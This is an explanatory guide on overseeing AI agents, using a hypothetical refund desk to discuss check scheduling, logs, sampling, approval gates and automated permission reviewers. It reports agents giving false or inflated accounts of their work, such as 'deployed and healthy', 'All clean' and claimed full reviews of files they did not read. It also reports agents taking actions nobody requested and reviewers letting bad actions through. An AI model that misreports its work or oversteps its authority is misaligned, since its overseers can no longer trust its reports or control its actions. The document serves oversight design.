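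Evidence from real failures is more persuasive. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs to the first fault that led to the failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. An AI model did the tracing. In 37 of the 88 runs where human annotators had marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the origin earlier than that mistake.

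Errors can also cluster later in a run. When Zhou and colleagues gave four steps in the middle of a simulated run a 75% success rate, the best schedule put more checks there. Another option is to check when something looks wrong. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that, on two benchmarks, checks triggered by learned warning signs cost less per task than checks at fixed intervals. The checker in that study was a larger AI model, and a person may find unpredictable interruptions harder to deal with.

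### Can people recognise and find the errors?

In the model, every result is clearly right or wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' own first study, people missed an error in five of the 40 trials, but two of those errors were debatable because the agent had chosen hotels that cost a little more but had better transport links. Standards also change during a run. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people changed their goals after seeing part of the result. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough".

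It is harder to defend the assumption that a person who looks at an error will find it. In the last of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged finished answers using either a standard display of the agent's steps or a redesigned one. The reported accuracy implies that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. With the redesigned display, they were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

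In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible tests. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Most had checked beyond the required tests, but often not in a way that could have exposed the fault. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from only six people. The researchers designed these defects to be hard to see, so the miss rate will not carry over directly to other work.

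Missed errors weaken the case for frequent checks. In the two-step example at 50% success, if the check after step one catches a share *d* of errors and the final check catches all of them, checking after each step takes 10 − 2*d* units of effort. If the first check misses more than a quarter of errors, a single check at the end again takes less effort. This calculation assumes the person goes back to the beginning to diagnose the fault. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a passed check rules out all earlier steps as the source of the fault, so someone who had wrongly approved step one would search in the wrong place.

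### Can the agent redo the work?

A redo needs a saved state to return to (see "Recovering from errors"), but returning to it may not be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have sufficed in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The person therefore has to correct the plan or policy, and writing the right instruction may be harder than the model's assumption of a constant correction time implies.

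The corrected agent may also be less reliable than before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes models whose earlier mistakes lead to later ones and, based on a manual analysis, estimates that between 20% and 48% of failures on three benchmarks resemble this pattern. The product formula still works up to the first error, since it only needs each step's success rate when no earlier step has failed. But after a redo, the old mistake may still be in the agent's context, so the original success rates could be too high. Removing the failed attempt from the context would at least take away the bad example.

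### Harm that nobody can redo

The model measures only time, so a wrong email from the refund desk would count as the few seconds needed to send another, and a mistaken $600 refund would count no more than a mistaken $60 one. At 99% success per step, the best schedule for the simulated 16-step run has only a final check, although about 15% of such runs would contain an error. With that schedule, the person would discover a mistaken deletion only after the data was gone.

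Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding money and risk to the cost of a redo, and requiring a check at high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. A higher redo cost would bring the checks closer together, but the equation would still assume that the agent can eventually put things right. Irreversible actions therefore need the mandatory check, and it has to come before the action.

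The model is therefore useful for the reversible stretches between gates. A gate can also serve as a scheduled check if the reviewer examines the work leading up to it. If the reviewer sees only the payee and the amount, the earlier steps are still unverified, and the step count should continue from the last real check.

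## Keeping the work visible

A human check can only cover what the reviewer can see. Someone therefore has to decide what the workflow displays, and five things are worth showing:

- **The plan**, before the run. This includes the proposed steps, the limits and any assumption behind them, for example that the refund desk's 30-day deadline counts from delivery and not from purchase.
- **A live record of actions**, during the run. Most people will only glance at it, so running totals and unusual actions belong at the top.
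- **The effects**: the files, records, amounts and recipients that actually changed, with the old and new values.
- **A mark on output that others will rely on**, which tells them that an AI system produced it and what anyone has checked since.
- **A log** from which someone who was not there can reconstruct the run.

A mark that reads only "AI-generated" may not achieve much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking experiment in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. A more useful mark on a refund would be "AI decision. Software matched the amount to the order. No person has read the case." *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that coding agents deliver finished work with a pack of evidence for the reviewer, but it does not test the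 idea.

### Effects should come from the system

The agent's closing message is the easiest part of a run to read, but the model wrote it, and it can differ from what happened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with records of the work they described. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

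Many of these misleading reports accompanied real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it applied to the previous version, and the new one had not started. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line confirming that the check had run, then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The reports came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so misleading reports may be more or less common inside companies.

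Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues ran a more controlled test, OverclaimBench, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to cover at least one file. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, either because it claimed a full review (about 53%) or because it didn't mention the gap (about 27%). Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

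An agent can also check its work and still be wrong. A stress test in *Incident-Arena* (2026) used a process out of the agent's reach that reintroduced a database fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as fixed after a test that had succeeded just before the fault returned. The system should therefore wait for the result to settle before reading it back. On the refund desk, for example, the payment system might accept an instruction at nine in the morning and reject it in the evening batch.

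A more capable model will not necessarily report its failures more reliably. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent was wrong in 64 of its 331 claims to have finished, and the weaker one in 118 of 214. But the weaker agent declared failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did, despite failing 71 tasks. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but an organisation that upgrades its model can't assume the new model's reports will be as informative as the old one's.

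A summary can be true and still leave out the most important change. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request, and could not reverse the change. A message that the task was complete would have been accurate, but only a list of changed records would have included the other customer.

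The harness or the target systems can produce a list of effects by recording the relevant values before and after each action. Suppose a refund agent's summary is "Refunded the order and emailed the customer." The effects list might show $60 in the payment queue, one email in the outbox and one new ledger entry. It might also show a cancelled subscription, which the summary leaves out and a clerk needs to see.

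System records have gaps too. The payment system can show that $60 went to a particular card but not that the customer qualified for it, and an effects list covers only the systems that send it data. The agent's explanation is still a useful clue to why it acted, as long as the display keeps it separate from the effects. Software can also check the explanation against the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its warnings were correct. They recommend using it to help reviewers, not to replace them.

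### What a log entry contains

*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes each step of a run by its type, input, output, time and context, of which context needs the most thought. In a worked example in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), the entry for a single tool call also records the session, the user, the model version, the step of the plan, the credential and the policy decision that allowed the call. An investigator could then find which calls used a particular token after the plan changed. In the PocketOS case, such an entry would have shown that a token meant for managing web domains was used to delete a volume, but only after the deletion.

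Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, recommend recording a person's decision, the model's call, its dispatch and its effect separately, because these may not match. They replayed 59 public n8n workflows with an approval step and found four that carried out the action after the reviewer chose "Reject". One of the four followed its rejection path but recorded "Approved". They also found that when a reviewer approved two cancellations in one reply, Google's agent framework carried out only one of them in every task they tried, although a log of the reviewer's clicks would show both as approved.

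An entry for one refund might look like this:

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Case and step | Case 412, payment |
| Time | 09:14:07 |
| Agent and version | Refund agent, with its model and instruction versions |
| Credential | Payment key, refunds only |
| Information used | Order record; refund rules, version 7 |
| Call | Pay $60 to the original card |
| Decision that allowed it | Below the limit for automatic payment |
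| Dispatch | Sent to the payment system, with its reference number |
| Earlier state | No refund on this order |
| Effect | Read back after the evening batch: $60 paid |

Different people need this information at different times. The clerk on duty needs alerts and the effects list while there is still time to pull a payment. Whoever reviews the daily sample needs the complete entries for those cases. A manager may look only at weekly totals, while an investigator needs everything, possibly months later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds end users, who should be able to inspect what an agent did on their behalf. It recommends that developers build the logging and that deploying organisations configure it, protect it and attach alerts.

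According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), investigators cannot reconstruct a run if its logs are unstructured, incomplete, scattered across systems or open to alteration. Using the same case number in the payment, email and ledger systems solves much of the scattering problem. To prevent alteration, the harness should write the log where the agent can't edit it.

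The organisation should keep logs for longer than its errors take to surface. The European Commission's *Article 26*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. A separate rule requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. It starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The Act does not prescribe a log format or particular fields, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. A refund desk probably falls outside the high-risk category, but six months is still a sensible starting point.

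### What people actually look at

The four forms of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues found each depend on different information:

- **A priori control:** people need to see which limits and default settings are in force, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
- **Co-planning:** people need to see the agent's assumptions, because what is obvious to them may be missing from the plan.
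- **Real-time monitoring:** people need signs of trouble that they can notice at a glance. The developers relied on cues such as an unusually long run.
- **Post hoc review:** people need test results and a comparison with the previous version. The developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else.

To save time, the developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent most on unfamiliar subjects. Several also treated the agreed plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. A display can help with this last problem by listing where the agent's tool calls differ from the plan, so nobody has to read the whole run to find the differences.

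Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. People could generally see outputs, changed files and the commands an agent had run. They were less sure why it had chosen those commands, how it used their data and what its helper agents were doing. Of the survey respondents, 62.6% doubted whether agents did what they claimed.

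People adjust their scrutiny to the situation. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. About 70% watched more closely when the work was important or risky. But people also paid less attention for reasons that had little to do with how much damage an error would do. 33.6% had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% supervised an agent less once it had performed reliably. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described shipping code without reading any of it, once it had passed a test.

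More information doesn't always help. Although 67% of respondents said they checked reasoning traces or logs, 42.1% sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or overload. Yet 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs. These answers are compatible because people have to follow a stream of reasoning throughout the run but can ignore a log until they have a question. Salerno and colleagues recommend prominently displaying important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has accessed. But redesigning a display can also do harm. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, a redesigned display made people more confident about wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

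The survey's volunteers reported their own behaviour, mostly by choosing from fixed options. People probably overstate how carefully they read, so the figures for skipping and becoming less careful may be too low.

### Evidence from usage data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of behaviour instead. It draws on interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface. The headline figures count different things:

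| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions | Claude Code sessions |
| Interruption by the user | 5% at around 10 sessions; about 9% for experienced users | Claude Code turns |
| At least one apparent safeguard | 80% | Tool calls |
| Apparent human involvement | 73% | Tool calls |
| Apparently irreversible | 0.8% | Tool calls |

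A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the first two rows as showing that experienced users shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. New users start with manual approval switched on, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start.

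An interruption does not necessarily mean that someone caught an error. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

Claude Code also pauses on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often paused to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), and in 11% of pauses it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that these pauses may not come at the right moments. They also can't replace monitoring, because an agent has no reason to pause if it hasn't detected the damage it caused (see "Recovering from errors").

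The three tool-call figures are estimates by Claude, which classified each call from its surrounding context. Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. In validation, Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of human oversight as upper bounds. However, a customer may have reviewers whom Anthropic cannot see. Some of the calls came from tests, and runs with many calls count for more than runs with few.

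The 0.8% figure is low partly because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can reverse most edits. The refund desk makes about five tool calls per case, and one of them sends an email, so about 20% of its calls would be irreversible. The data is also from late 2025 and early 2026, and people may have given agents more freedom since then.

### How many cases to sample

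Alerts and totals miss bad judgements that break no rule, so somebody has to read individual cases. The more cases they read, the sooner they are likely to find an error.

If a share *p* of decisions is wrong and a reviewer picks *n* cases at random, the chance that every one is right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For that chance to reach 95%, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*):

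- At a 2% error rate, this gives 148.3, so the reviewer needs 149 cases.
- At 1%, it gives 298.1, so the reviewer needs 299.

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answers, 150 and 300.

A sample of 149 would use almost all of the refund desk's daily capacity of 150 careful examinations. Suppose the desk uses 80 of these for approvals and the other 70 to sample the remaining cases, where 2% of decisions are also wrong. The chance of finding at least one error in a day is 1 − 0.98^70, or about 76%. It rises to 94% over two days and almost 99% over three.

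On average, the sample contains 1.4 wrong decisions a day. If the reviewers read cases before the evening batch, they can pull those payments, but most of the day's errors will still go through. The sample is mainly useful for showing what kinds of error the AI is making and whether they are becoming more common.

One day's result is weak evidence about the error rate. If the rate doubled to 4%, about one day in 17 would still produce a sample with no errors. A five-day total shows the change much more clearly, because the desk would expect to find seven errors at the usual rate and 14 at the doubled rate.

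Sampling detects a problem sooner when it affects more cases. Suppose a change to the refund rules makes 20% of decisions wrong, which costs $1,200 an hour. Reviewers who read seven cases an hour have a 79% chance of seeing an error within the first hour and a 96% chance within two. If they save all 70 cases for the end of the day, they will almost certainly find the problem, but only after it has cost $12,000.

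These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, people caught only about half of the wrong answers. At that rate, if 2% of cases contain errors, reviewers will notice errors in only about 1%. The desk would then need to sample 299 cases, which takes more than four days, for the same 95% chance of catching at least one error.

The sample also has to be random. Ordinary software should draw it from the log, because neither the agent nor a busy clerk will choose a representative set. The desk can add cases from categories that worry it, such as new refund rules, but should count them separately. When a reviewer finds an error, the log can help locate others like it. For example, if the agent misread version 7 of the refund rules, a search for that version will find the other cases that may have the same fault, including those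 that nobody sampled.

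## Requiring approval before consequential actions

Sampling still lets most of the refund desk's wrong payments go out, so the desk requires staff approval before paying its largest refunds. In the illustrative figures, 80 of the 1,000 daily requests lead to refunds above $200. Staff review all 80, about eight an hour, which leaves them time for the daily sample.

The $200 limit applies to the total refunded on an order, and the gate holds back the email along with the payment.

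### From the tool call to the decision

The gate first has to intercept the action. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an agent framework in which a policy determines which tool calls wait for a person, and the policy can depend on the call's arguments. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, which documents a similar toolkit, gives an example where payments above $1,000 wait for a person and smaller ones go through without approval, which is close to the refund desk's rule.

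The approval check belongs next to the tool that makes the payment. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, so a payment by a helper agent in the middle could bypass both. Approval checks cannot cover some tools at all. AI SDK's approvals, for example, do not cover tools that a model provider runs on its own servers. The testing software described in *Tool Approval*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is stricter. When approval is switched on, it rejects any call that no rule covers, and it reports an error if someone connects a remote tool whose calls it cannot intercept.

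The harness then saves the state of the run and stops. In OpenAI's framework, the run returns a list of pending actions and a saved state, which the organisation can keep in a database until somebody approves or rejects the actions. According to Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a workflow on its platform can wait for months without keeping an agent running.

Next, the clerk needs to see the action. Cloudflare advises showing exactly what the action will do, including all the arguments, but the arguments do not always reveal its effect. For example, the command "make clean" runs whatever clean-up instructions a software project contains, which could delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

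*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that runs each command before an AI reviewer decides whether to approve it. The system takes a snapshot, runs the command in a container with no network access, and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, the system restores the snapshot. On tasks that hid destructive behaviour inside an ordinary-looking tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. The system blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. The researchers built these tasks themselves, but their system also had the lowest rate of harm on an existing benchmark.

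The refund desk can't rehearse a payment or an email like this, because no snapshot can restore a customer's inbox. It can calculate the effect from its own records, though, and put it beside the proposed action:

| What the clerk sees | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund $250 to the original card |
| Effect | $250 of a $310 order refunded; no earlier refund |
| Rule applied | Damaged goods, reported within 30 days of delivery |
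| The AI's reason | The customer's photo shows a cracked screen |
| Checked by software | The card and the order total |
| Not checked by anyone | Whether the photo shows this item |
| Approval expires | At this evening's payment batch |

The second-last row tells the clerk where to look.

### Binding the approval to one action

The harness records who made the decision, what they decided, when and why, and the exact call the clerk saw. AI SDK has an optional setting that signs each approval request. The signature covers the tool's name and the call's ID and arguments, so the approval becomes invalid if any of them changes. For example, an approval to pay $250 to the original card would not cover a payment of $260 or a payment to a different card.

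Circumstances can also change after a call is approved, even if the call itself stays the same. Suppose a clerk approves the $250 refund at ten o'clock, and at eleven a colleague refunds the same order by hand. If the first refund goes ahead in the evening, the customer gets the money twice. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), ties each approval to the current state of the task and rejects it if that state has changed, the approval has expired or it has already been used.

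Course slides from UT Austin also recommend a last-moment recheck. In one exercise, a student's score changes after a tool has received approval to publish grades for 120 students. The approval lapses if it covers the file of scores, but if it covers only the course name, the tool publishes a grade that nobody approved.

A short expiry time on an approval limits how much can change before the action is taken, but it also means more repeat requests. The refund desk's approvals can last until the evening batch, when software checks again that nobody has already refunded the order.

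After the reviewer decides, the run resumes from its saved state. LangChain's framework then rechecks the condition that triggered the review. If the condition no longer holds, the framework ignores the reviewer's answer, even a refusal, and runs the tool. Suppose the refund desk requires approval for every refund once the day's total passes $50,000. A clerk refuses a refund late in the evening, but the run resumes after midnight, when the total has reset to zero, and the payment goes out. A condition based on something fixed, such as the refund amount, does not have this problem.

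Long waits create another difficulty, because the organisation may have updated the agent in the meantime. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* recommends storing a version number with the saved state and resuming with the matching version. (For how to resume without repeating an action, see "Recovering from errors".)

### Silence, refusal and edits

If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not happen. OpenAI recommends this for security work, and IMDA recommends it for agents in general. Cloudflare's examples include a reminder after four hours, a transfer to a manager after 24 hours and a time limit of seven days. The refund desk needs shorter intervals, perhaps a reminder after one hour and a transfer to a supervisor after two. A refund still awaiting approval at the evening batch stays unpaid until the next day, and the customer gets a note about the delay.

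An agent might keep requesting an action after a clerk refuses it, so AI SDK suggests instructing the model not to retry. It also helps if the clerk gives a reason, such as "The order was only $160", so that the agent can correct its request.

LangChain has a separate option, "respond", for a person to answer in place of a tool. Its documentation warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model receives the message as a successful result. If a clerk tried to refuse a payment by typing "not this one" under "respond", the payment would stop, but the agent might still tell the customer that the money was on its way.

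Clerks can also edit the action, for example by changing $600 to $60. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because after a large one the model may reconsider its approach and run the tool again. UK AISI's software lets reviewers change the arguments but not the tool, and logs both the original and edited calls. At the refund desk, the email and the ledger must use the new amount too. If a correction affects several steps, it's simpler to refuse with a reason and let the agent prepare the case again.

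Some interfaces offer an "always approve" button. In OpenAI's framework, this choice covers the same tool for the rest of the run and still applies if the run is saved and resumed. Clicking it once for the payment tool would let every later refund in that run go through without approval, so the desk should not offer the option for payments.

### How carefully people approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared how 15 systems ask for approval and found that most ask about single commands or calls. A long task can therefore produce dozens of requests.

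Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone does not show whether users review the requests carefully. If 2% of the refund desk's large refunds are wrong, a clerk who caught every error would approve 98% of them, and so would a clerk who refused 2% at random.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that measures attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

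Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Given the same commands, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused six that it had allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic set up this comparison and sells the product that did best in it. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a deleted file would not have mattered to them, and people may read more carefully when their own work is at stake. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, the catch rate was only 13.6%, and the gate would be weak even if real users did three times as well.

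Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic thinks this is because people examine plans more closely. Users may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with and rejecting it is the normal way to ask for changes. Either way, people seem more willing to exercise judgement on a few substantial decisions than on many small ones. However, a plan does not show the details of each action.

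Too many requests can also lead people to remove the approval step. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off.

### Code reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people who, in their ordinary work, repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into ten equal groups and combined the corresponding groups across people.

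| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

This looks like approval fatigue, but the code may also have improved. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. If later code contained fewer faults, approving more of it was the right response.

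Several findings suggest that reviewers may have been approving AI-written code out of habit. Approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, the size of the proposed changes stayed about the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the first half of the year. The reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who approves a change has less to comment on. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests longer queues but not necessarily less careful reading.

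Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes, so they were not approving automatically. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. Each would take the refund desk little effort, but the study did not test whether they help.

### Rules that people set in advance

Letting people decide once for a whole category of actions also reduces the number of approval requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs in a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

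One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Approve everything | Automated review first | Rules set in advance |
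|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules blocked the least overreach because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at the time, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked no legitimate actions, since every action in that category was overreach, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

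Yan's analysis doesn't explain why people approved more after setting rules. Perhaps they felt they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison of approval rates leaves out actions that an "allow" or "never" rule had already decided. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group was statistically reliable. The groups felt about equally in control, so asking staff whether they feel in control will not reveal a weak approval gate.

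The model in the second group referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so the 53.9% measures their performance, not the model's. These participants saw eight fewer requests than the first group but showed no sign of being more careful. However, a session of about two minutes is too short to show much fatigue.

People did far better here than in Anthropic's experiment, possibly because the requests described each action in plain language. Overreach was also much more common here, and refusing one strange request gives people a reason to read the next. The testers in Anthropic's experiment each saw only one dangerous command per session.

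Rules like these work only if software can identify which tools spend money or delete things. Yan tested whether an AI model could label tools by consequence from their names, descriptions and expected inputs. Three people independently labelled 120 tools, and Yan used 20 of those tools to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model's labels matched theirs on the main kind of action 90% of the time and on the full set of action labels 69% of the time.

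Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels on different runs. The labels also rate whole tools, not individual calls. They could provide a first draft of an inventory, but someone should check every tool that can move money or delete data.

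### Automated reviewers

A common alternative is to let another AI model answer most approval requests. Claude Code's version, *auto mode*, became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the starting mode on every plan, from version 2.1.283 onwards.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Tools that only read or search run without review. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because people can inspect them afterwards through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to the automated reviewer.

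The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the reviewer would judge the agent's actions rather than its justifications. In the company's tests, including both the explanations and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach.

Review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs on the side of blocking, and only the actions it flags go on to a slower check that reasons before it answers. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

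After the reviewer blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands decisions back to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available. This rule catches an agent that is blocked repeatedly, but it doesn't depend on how doubtful the reviewer was about any one action. If the reviewer wrongly allows an action, no person is asked to approve it.

UK AISI's software can hand over individual cases by arranging reviewers in a chain. Each reviewer can approve a call, reject it or pass it to the next, and the last reviewer is a person. This would suit the refund desk better. Ordinary software could reject any refund larger than the order, and an automated reviewer could approve the clear cases below $200. A clerk would get whatever the reviewer passed on and would still see every refund above $200.

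Anthropic used an AI model to grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. However, the people who chose automated review may have worked on different tasks, and the figures cover only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share data. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

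### Why the error rates differ so much

Independent researchers have reported much higher error rates for the same product. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for routine technical work, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Each request was deliberately unclear about which targets it covered or how much risk was acceptable. In response to these requests, Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something.

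For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same requests in November on newer versions of three products. They then repeated the decisions after adding one sentence to each request that stated what the agent was allowed to touch.

| Test of Claude Code's automated reviewer | Bad actions missed | Proper actions blocked |
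|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use by employees | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, experiment with testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, unclear requests | 81.0%, or 70.3% of those it reviewed | 31.9% of those it reviewed |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, unclear requests | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, limits stated | 8% of 24 | 2% |

Only a small part of the gap in the April study arose because some actions were never reviewed. More than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code does not send for review, but the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the bad actions it did review.

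Most of the remaining difference comes from what counts as a bad action. Anthropic's 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, and the testers' commands were clearly dangerous. AmPermBench's bad actions often look ordinary. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range. The benchmark's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not state that limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. When the limit was added to the request, the reviewer blocked the same action.

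Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 bad actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For these products, stating the limits reduced the share of misses from 67–92% to 8–26%, where the first range comes from a repeat of the original decisions. Proper actions also got through more often. When the agents redid all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no bad actions in 384 runs.

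A stronger model was not a substitute. For OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, the stronger model missed slightly more bad actions than the standard one. For Claude Code, the number of missed bad actions fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-stage questions and the software treats a missing answer as a block. In another set of tasks, this setup blocked 134 of 224 proper actions, up from 23 with the standard model.

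The sentences about limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real instructions seldom are. The sample for Claude Code is also small, and the reviewer was inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds. Anthropic's 17% is based on 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. We can't use any of these figures to predict the error rate at a refund desk.

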